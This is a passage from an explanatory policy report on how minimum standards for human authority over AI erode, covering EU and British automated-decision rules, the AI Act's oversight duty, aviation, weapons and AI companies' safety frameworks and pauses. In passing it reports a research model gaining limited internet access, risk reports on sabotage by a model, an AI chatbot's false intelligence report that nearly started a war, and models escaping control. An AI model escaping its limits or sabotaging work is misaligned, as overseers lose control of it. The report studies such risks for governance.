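The act also improved the definition of a solely automated decision, which is now one with no "meaningful human involvement". EU regulators had put that test only into guidelines, whereas the act puts it into statute. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about the cases in which human involvement counts as meaningful. They could use that power to rule out reflexive approvals or to accept them. Accepting them would weaken the minimum, much as counting ponds weakened the wetlands goal.

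The European Commission proposed a milder change in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. It would have turned the right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and let them rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. A bank would then have had less reason to ask an employee to assess a loan application, even when it could easily do so. The Commission presented this as a clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that it moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

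The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were less keen. Their first draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It then had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until the two agree on a text, Article 22 keeps its original wording.

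### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further, because it also regulates systems that only advise. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring staff, scoring credit and assessing claims for public benefits, as well as AI that keeps products such as lifts and medical devices safe.

Companies have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They must be able to override the system's output in any particular situation and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations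 that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This minimum addresses effective authority more directly than the others here, but it only requires companies to make oversight possible. It doesn't set a level of performance that overseers must reach. Officials who caught only 30% of the system's errors might still satisfy it if they had the right training, information and controls. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. Inspectors can check whether a stop button works much more easily than whether an official remains aware of a bias. Scoring officials on how many planted errors they catch would be one way to quantify the duty.

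The only number in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. In these areas, a false match can deprive someone of their freedom, as it did in the Detroit arrest that Green described.

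None of these duties for high-risk systems is in force yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due to start (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*).

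The legislators explained that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them, so keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Of these cases, this one comes closest to Meadows' trap, since officials fell behind a deadline and legislators moved it. It isn't a pure example, because Parliament and the Council left the wording of Article 14 alone and made the new dates fixed. The Commission had suggested that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with the new dates only as an outer limit.

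The delay matters more because the act largely exempts systems that are already on sale. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without new obligations unless the design changes significantly. A hiring system released in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years, while a competitor's released in January 2028 would have to comply. Companies often update AI products, though, which may bring many of them under the rules sooner. The original act set a separate final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

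A related duty did become weaker. From February 2025, companies and agencies had to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The legislators thought the stricter duty burdened small firms in particular. Staff who understand AI poorly are less likely to notice its mistakes, although the separate requirement of competent overseers for high-risk systems should limit the damage.

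Like the American nursing-home minimums in 2024, Article 14 has a settled text, but most of the cost of complying is still to come. Courts and Congress removed the nursing-home minimums before homes had to meet them. The EU won't necessarily do the same, but companies that don't want to comply have at least another year to lobby.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airlines have reduced their cockpit crews several times. In the 1950s a long-distance airliner might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the radio operator and navigator unnecessary, and computers later took over most of the engineer's work. Pilots' unions disputed that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without an engineer, but in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that they could.

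The required number of pilots has stayed at two since then. American rules require at least two pilots on every scheduled airline flight in a large aircraft, and EU rules require two on commercial jets. Anyone on board can check compliance by counting, as with California's nurse ratios.

The main attempt to loosen the rule concerned long flights, which usually carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on a way for one pilot to fly the A350 alone during cruise, the middle part of a flight, while the other slept. These flights would then need only two pilots. The companies hoped to begin carrying passengers this way in 2025.

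The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considered writing rules for flights with one pilot at the controls. It commissioned a group of research institutes, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, to study whether these flights would be at least as safe as flights with two. The study, published in 2025, found that nobody could show this with present cockpits.

One reason is that two pilots check each other's actions, and if one falls ill, the other is already at the controls. Another is that a pilot alone at night is more likely to become drowsy, with nobody there to notice. The resting pilot would also be slow to help, because people who wake suddenly are groggy for a while and this pilot would have to understand an emergency in that state. A lone pilot who goes to the toilet also leaves the controls unattended.

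EASA dropped its plan for early rules on single-pilot cruise and turned to technology that could help two pilots fly more safely. The two-pilot rule held, but the finding applies only to present cockpits. A cockpit that reliably detects an unconscious pilot and can land the plane by itself might pass the same test. Airlines could then drop a pilot without lowering the safety standard, although people would have less authority over the flight. The French safety principle for trams and metros works the same way.

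Two pilots in a cockpit could in theory be as passive as officials who sign without reading, so aviation guards against this by testing them. European airline pilots must pass a check every six months, usually in a simulator, where examiners can simulate an engine failure or switch off the automation. No other minimum discussed here comes with regular tests of whether people can still do the work. The tests don't remove the problem entirely. In 2013 the American regulator warned airlines that constant use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often.

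Pilots' unions also defend the rule. In 2018 the US House passed a bill that provided for research on single-pilot cargo aircraft. The unions campaigned against the provision, and Congress left it out of the final law. Pilots have an interest in the outcome because smaller crews would mean fewer jobs, but they also know the work and would be on the aircraft if something went wrong.

### Nuclear launches and autonomous weapons

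In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) connects such commitments with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system detected what looked like an American missile launch. Petrov judged correctly that it was a false alarm and didn't report an attack to his superiors.

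The statement is short and not legally binding. It doesn't define control, and neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures. It also covers only the final decision, so a president who decided to launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have complied. The statement therefore protects only nominal authority, and each country decides for itself whether and how to protect effective authority. Russia, which has the largest arsenal, took no part in it.

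The matching American legislation is slightly more specific. In the defence authorisation act of December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or undermine the checks that confirm an order is genuine. This is a statement of policy with no penalty attached. In 2023 several members of Congress proposed a stricter bill that would have banned spending federal money on the launch of a nuclear weapon by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress didn't pass it.

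No public evidence shows that either country has broken the commitment, but outsiders would be unlikely to know if one had. The commitment is also easy to keep, because neither president has an obvious reason to give up the decision to start a nuclear war. Both have reasons to want faster warnings and advice, but the commitment allows those.

For other weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. Weapons that select and attack targets without further human input must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

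The Congressional Research Service's primer on autonomous weapons explains that the directive does not require a human decision before each attack, though people often assume it does. The appropriate level of judgment can differ from one weapon to another, and a person may exercise it by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. This flexibility is sensible for a ship's defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person could be fatal, but it makes the directive a poor fixed standard. As weapons get faster and commanders get used to them, officials can come to regard a lower level of judgment as appropriate without changing the directive's text.

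To help make erosion visible, Congress has required the Pentagon since late 2023 to notify its oversight committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. That requirement wouldn't cover a change in what is considered appropriate if the directive's wording stayed the same.

The military is meanwhile trying to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", with AI support for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). In the autumn he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and AI. The Pentagon has kept its principles for responsible AI, which require staff to use appropriate judgment and be able to trace how a system reached its result.

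There is still no agreed international minimum. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding ban and rules by 2026, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A human decision-maker may provide little protection, as an incident from the spring of 2026 shows. CNN disclosed it on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the American war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

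The military prepared to intercept it. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

According to Schuler's summary of CNN's account, the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and it reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts to reach its mistaken conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. Readers apparently took the familiar format as a sign of conventional analysis.

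That second step may have done as much harm as the first. A report in the standard format used to take a trained person some time to write, so readers could automatically take the format as a sign that somebody had weighed the evidence. Once a chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, they can't judge from it how much work went into the conclusion, but they may keep trusting it for a while out of habit.

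Humans were in the loop throughout. An analyst chose to use the chatbot and circulate the result, other people ordered the aircraft into the air, and any of them could have stopped. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the commanders kept formal authority but didn't know enough to use it well, so the AI's conclusion determined what they did. They regained effective authority only when someone looked at the evidence behind the report.

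The incident can also support the opposite conclusion, since people found the error and nobody boarded the ship. If an automated system had gone straight from the chatbot's answer to an attack, nobody would have had the chance to catch the error. Human review worked here once officials had the original intelligence, time to read it and the power to call off the operation. But CNN's sources said the discovery came just before the planned boarding, and no rule seems to have ensured that it came in time. Military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and procedures, and CNN found no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

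Petrov was in a better position in some respects than the readers of the report on the ship, because he had reasons for doubt that didn't come from the machine. He expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles than the handful the warning system showed, and ground radar didn't confirm the launch. The readers had a finished document that had already merged its sources, which made it hard to check one against another.

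CNN relied on four anonymous sources and couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. One near miss also isn't enough to tell whether AI makes such errors more common. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers identified the wrong building and several rounds of human review failed to catch the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their data. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

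Researchers at Wharton found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model even when they know it is wrong, according to Defense One (2026). The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Anthropic's testers behaved similarly, approving most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Speed also makes checking harder. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that AI tools in the Iran war searched data for potential targets far faster than any person could. Keating, citing Bloomberg, says US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. Many people worked in parallel, and planners had probably chosen some targets long before. Even so, at 1,000 targets a day, giving each one an hour of one person's attention would take 125 reviewers working eight hours a day.

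One of the places hit that day was a school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. Outdated data was the likely cause, and it is still unclear what part the Pentagon's AI command system, Maven, played. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded with an upgrade that has the system recheck the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. This automated check may well prevent some errors, but it does nothing to help the people who approve the recommendations.

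The existing legal minimums for weapons wouldn't have prevented the ship incident. The nuclear statement concerns launches, and Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons that choose their own targets. In the ship incident, a chatbot supplied a fact and people made every decision. A minimum that covered this case would have to apply earlier. For example, it could require analysts to mark which conclusions came from AI, and someone else to check those conclusions against the original sources before anyone acts.

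### Cost, speed and rivals

| Minimum | What it protects | What had happened by December 2026 | Main pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU right against solely automated decisions | Human involvement, which courts expect to be real | Kept so far; the Commission proposed loosening it | Cost |
| British replacement | Mostly the chance to ask for a person afterwards | Looser than the EU rule since February 2026 | Cost |
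| EU duty of human oversight | Effective authority, through the system's design | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Cost and late standards |
| Two pilots | Presence in the cockpit, backed by tests of skill | Kept | Cost |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Nominal authority over the final decision | No public sign of a breach | Speed |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | An "appropriate" level of judgment | Wording kept in the 2023 revision | Speed and rivals |
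| International rules on autonomous weapons | Undecided | No binding rules agreed | Rivals |

The pressure on the civil rules came mainly from cost, but also from rivalry. The Commission's proposals followed a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued that heavy regulation was making European technology firms less competitive. In the military cases, rivalry is the main reason given for speed. According to extracts from CNN's report in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials say the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI in case it has to fight China.

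Cost can't be the whole explanation, because airlines would save money with fewer pilots and the two-pilot rule has held anyway. One difference is that anyone who wants to remove a pilot has to show that flights would remain at least as safe. The study for EASA found that nobody could, which was a reason to keep the rule. British ministers didn't have to show that automated decisions would be as accurate as human ones before they made automation easier, and the EU treated missing standards as a reason to delay the duty in the AI Act.

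Another difference is that the two-pilot rule binds competitors equally. An airline that keeps two pilots doesn't lose business to one that flies with a single pilot, because American and European regulators forbid single-pilot airline flights. Passengers also have an interest in the rule, and a crash leads to a public investigation. But a person who loses a benefit because of a careless automated decision may never learn that the decision was wrong, and the agency that saved money on reviewers may not find out either.

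Armed forces have no common regulator, so each can cite the others' progress as a reason to reduce human involvement. Binding international rules could ease that pressure if states could verify compliance. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a state that expects to gain from faster weapons can block or weaken the rules.

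## What happened to the standards AI companies set for themselves?

AI developers wrote many of the first rules for advanced AI themselves. Their safety frameworks are published policies that set out which dangers a company tests for and which safeguards it then requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by October 2025 thirteen organisations had one. These organisations can change their frameworks at any time, but they date each revision, so readers can trace how the standards have changed.

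Safety frameworks mostly cover dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They don't directly cover human authority over decisions, so a company could meet every requirement while AI systems took over most of its decisions. The rules for AI that does AI research are more relevant to human authority, but they too are based on how likely a catastrophe is, not on whether people can still change what the AI does.

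### Risk compared with what?

A company can assess a model's total risk or its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what already exists. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for calculating their probability. But the estimate depends on the baseline used for comparison.

| Baseline | What the company asks | When the baseline moves |
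| --- | --- | --- |
| A world without AI | Could someone do more harm with this model than with no AI at all? | Never |
| A past year | Could they do more harm than with the models of, say, 2023? | Never |
| The company's last model | Is this one much more dangerous than the one we already offer? | With each of its releases |
| A competitor's model | Is it much more dangerous than what others already offer? | With each release by a competitor |

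Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that AI causes some disaster, and companies release any model that raises this chance by no more than a twentieth. If each new model becomes the baseline for the next, the chance rises to 1.05%, then 1.10%. It reaches 2.65% after twenty releases and 7% after forty, even though every model passed. If the companies had kept the original 1% as their baseline, the limit would have stayed at 1.05% and the second model would have failed.

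In their October 2025 review of the frameworks, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, the image Meadows used for eroding goals. They object only to measuring marginal risk against competitors, not to marginal risk in general.

### What the companies wrote about competitors

At least six of the thirteen frameworks refer to competitors' models, openly or by implication. Microsoft and Amazon say little about them, but they consider what a model adds to existing tools, which could include other companies' models. Meta's February 2025 framework goes further, because a model reaches its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe wouldn't happen without that particular model. Taken literally, if two companies' models could each help a terrorist succeed, neither would be critical, because the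 terrorist could use the other.

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no clause about competitors. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also promises to stay "more protective than the other AI developer", but this adds very little protection because that developer's safeguards are by definition poor. Most of the protection comes from OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk.

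Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

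Google DeepMind's 2024 framework didn't mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the argument that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. It also still says that it may relax security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security.

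Only Anthropic and OpenAI explain their clauses in any detail. They argue that if a dangerous model is already available without safeguards, strict safeguards on another model do little to reduce the total risk. Williams and colleagues find this intuitive. They add a motive that none of the frameworks mentions: safeguards take time and money, so a company may fall behind if it alone keeps them.

They reply that a company can rarely know enough to use the argument. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without being sure whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Judging a competitor's model is even harder, and outsiders can't see many of the competitor's safeguards.

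Even with perfect information, the argument works only for some dangers. For deliberate misuse, it works only if criminals know about the careless company's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from combining two models. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second careless company makes things worse. The risk of losing control of a model also grows with the number of careless models. If each has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2% with two models and almost 6% with six.

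Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops a fatal disease after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's operator could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable. The French GAMAB principle for railways doesn't allow comparisons with unsafe systems.

The GovAI review analyzes what companies allowed themselves to do, and it doesn't report that any company had used its clause. It also notes a pressure in the other direction, because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

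### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy has the longest history. The 2023 version defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

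The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December 2026, lists the policy's revisions. These are some that affect how strict the policy is.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Broader exception for competitors; full tests every six months instead of three |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
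| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | No more commitment to pause; new public risk reports and safety goals |
| April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause; a trust that oversees the company can demand outside review |
| July 2026 | Narrower definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

Some of the early changes look like small cases of eroding goals. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of updates that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that it then doubled the interval. It explained that rushing makes the tests worse, which is plausible. The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first put the stricter security standard into practice. The company argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't much affect the dangers in question.

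The big change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it. Tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so the company often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. The American government had become less interested in regulating AI. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. A study by the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

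In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but the stronger security it had planned for more capable models is now a recommendation to the industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors had weaker ones, whereas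 it now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

This only partly fits Meadows' trap of eroding goals, because Anthropic lowered its promises without removing any safeguard it had already introduced. A strict best-performance standard would not have prevented the weaker promises, because it protects only results that someone has achieved, and nobody had achieved the security that Anthropic stopped promising. But unchanged safeguards offer less protection as models become more dangerous, so a fixed limit on risk would have required Anthropic to strengthen them.

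One threshold is a better example of eroding goals. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had controlled the risks. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached that threshold, but said this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the speed of AI progress. Anthropic still examines the danger. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it now publishes risk reports every three to six months. But it moved the point at which its strictest duties begin just as its models were approaching that point.

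Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it. They worried most about losing the commitment to pause, because breaking it would have drawn public criticism and perhaps attention from regulators, while a report that admits to high risk probably won't. They also feared other companies would copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reports. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the exception for competitors had already made the promise conditional. They concluded that an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Some people lost trust in Anthropic anyway, because it had let them believe the promise was binding.

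The old promise had another weakness, which resembles the ratchet effect. If a model passed a threshold, Anthropic would have had to add expensive safeguards or pause, so it had an incentive not to admit that the model had passed. Now that less depends on the results, the company may report them more candidly.

The new public goals come close to Meadows' advice. Anthropic promises to try not to make them less ambitious merely because it can't reach them. It gave itself until January 2027 to build a method for finding holes in its safeguards that beat all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company finished this in October 2026. The goals aren't binding, though, and Anthropic both sets them and decides whether it has met them.

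### When competitors still count

An appendix to the current policy describes when competitors' behaviour obliges Anthropic to act. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is likely due to automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
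| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

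These promises don't cover the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A single company with poor safeguards releases Anthropic from the obligation in the second row, so that obligation depends most on the least careful competitor, the reverse of a best-performance standard. The obligation in the third row does follow the best performer, as long as copying it is affordable.

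In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its definition of the research threshold, so that it doesn't count as passed if AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its promise to delay then depends mainly on whether Anthropic has a clear lead, and with OpenAI so close behind, it could probably argue that it doesn't.

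### Pauses that no promise required

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused. OpenAI had done so twice by then.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, connected with an OpenAI model evaluation. The other was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training and began rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

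Two weeks later OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The threshold, written in advance, worked as intended when the company said stronger safeguards were needed.

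OpenAI stopped all training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any training run this advanced. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. The proposal would make the standard stricter, although rewriting a standard just as a model reaches its highest threshold would be an obvious opportunity to weaken it.

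Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new advanced models.

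Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Outside pressure may have contributed. That month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters.

The pauses weaken the argument that a company can't afford to stop alone. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost. But these pauses lasted weeks, and the policy change was meant for a case where safeguards might take much longer. A company might not survive a two-year delay even if it can afford one of six weeks.

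A voluntary pause is also a poor substitute for a standard. Anthropic decided when to begin the pause, what counts as enough progress and when to end it, so outsiders can't judge whether it paused too late or resumed too soon. Amodei proposed a more definite rule, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try this itself, but with a 14-day wait.

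### Racing to the top

Anthropic has long hoped that competition would raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

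There is some evidence that Anthropic's framework influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on the frameworks. Anthropic's own assessment in February was more mixed. The company had also hoped that passing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this had mostly not happened.

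Amodei concedes that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety, and considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. If so, other companies could copy the best safety practices in the field and still be unsafe, while also having more powerful models. Since Amodei agrees that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees little reason to accept the extra speed.

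A race to the top also doesn't stop the leader from weakening its own commitments. If companies copy Anthropic when it promises more, they may also copy it when it promises less. As with yardstick competition, holding every company to the best practice that any of them has *ever* adopted would prevent this.

Even then, the standard might be low. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve frameworks on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A hypothetical framework combining the best existing practice on each criterion scored 52%.

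A company that copied the best framework would score 35%, and even one that combined the best parts of every framework would fall far short of what the graders wanted. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. A best-performance standard can't supply a practice that no company has, so companies would need a standard from outside their industry for that.

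The exact scores depend on which criteria the graders chose and how strictly they applied them. The scores also measure what companies write rather than what they do, and a company might protect its models well but describe this badly, or the reverse. The grading came before the changes of 2026, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause but began publishing much fuller reports.

### A limit on capability itself

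On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the plan, under which a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, which brings the proposal closer to human decision authority than most existing frameworks. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and that shared rules would let each company know what its competitors had to do.

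The limits would rise as confidence in safety grows, which is compatible with Meadows' remedies as long as the confidence rests on evidence. They would also rise as human capabilities grow, which is riskier because, if those capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, each stronger model would raise the baseline for judging the next.

OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model reaches a limit. The model gives a probability to each word that could come next, and its perplexity is one divided by the average (geometric mean) of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. If it gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

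Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

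A company near the limit would want its model to score badly. It could game the test by leaving the kinds of text the test uses out of the training data, much as Soviet managers avoided producing more than the plan required. OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, which would make such gaming harder, but it did not say where the first limit should be or what a company would have to show to pass it.

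## What could keep a standard for human authority in place politically?

A company can lower a limit it set for itself by publishing a new policy, while a legislature has to vote. Congress still postponed its deficit limits and cleared its scorecards, and many members who voted for this would have said they wanted smaller deficits. Meadows' trap doesn't fully explain that, because in her account people come to accept the lower standard, whereas governments also abandon standards they still believe in.

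### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained one reason in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. If people believe this, they stay away. But if they build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them, and because people can foresee that, they build. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when it is made, but breaking it does less harm when the time comes to keep it. This problem arises in the example even though the government means well and its preferences don't change.

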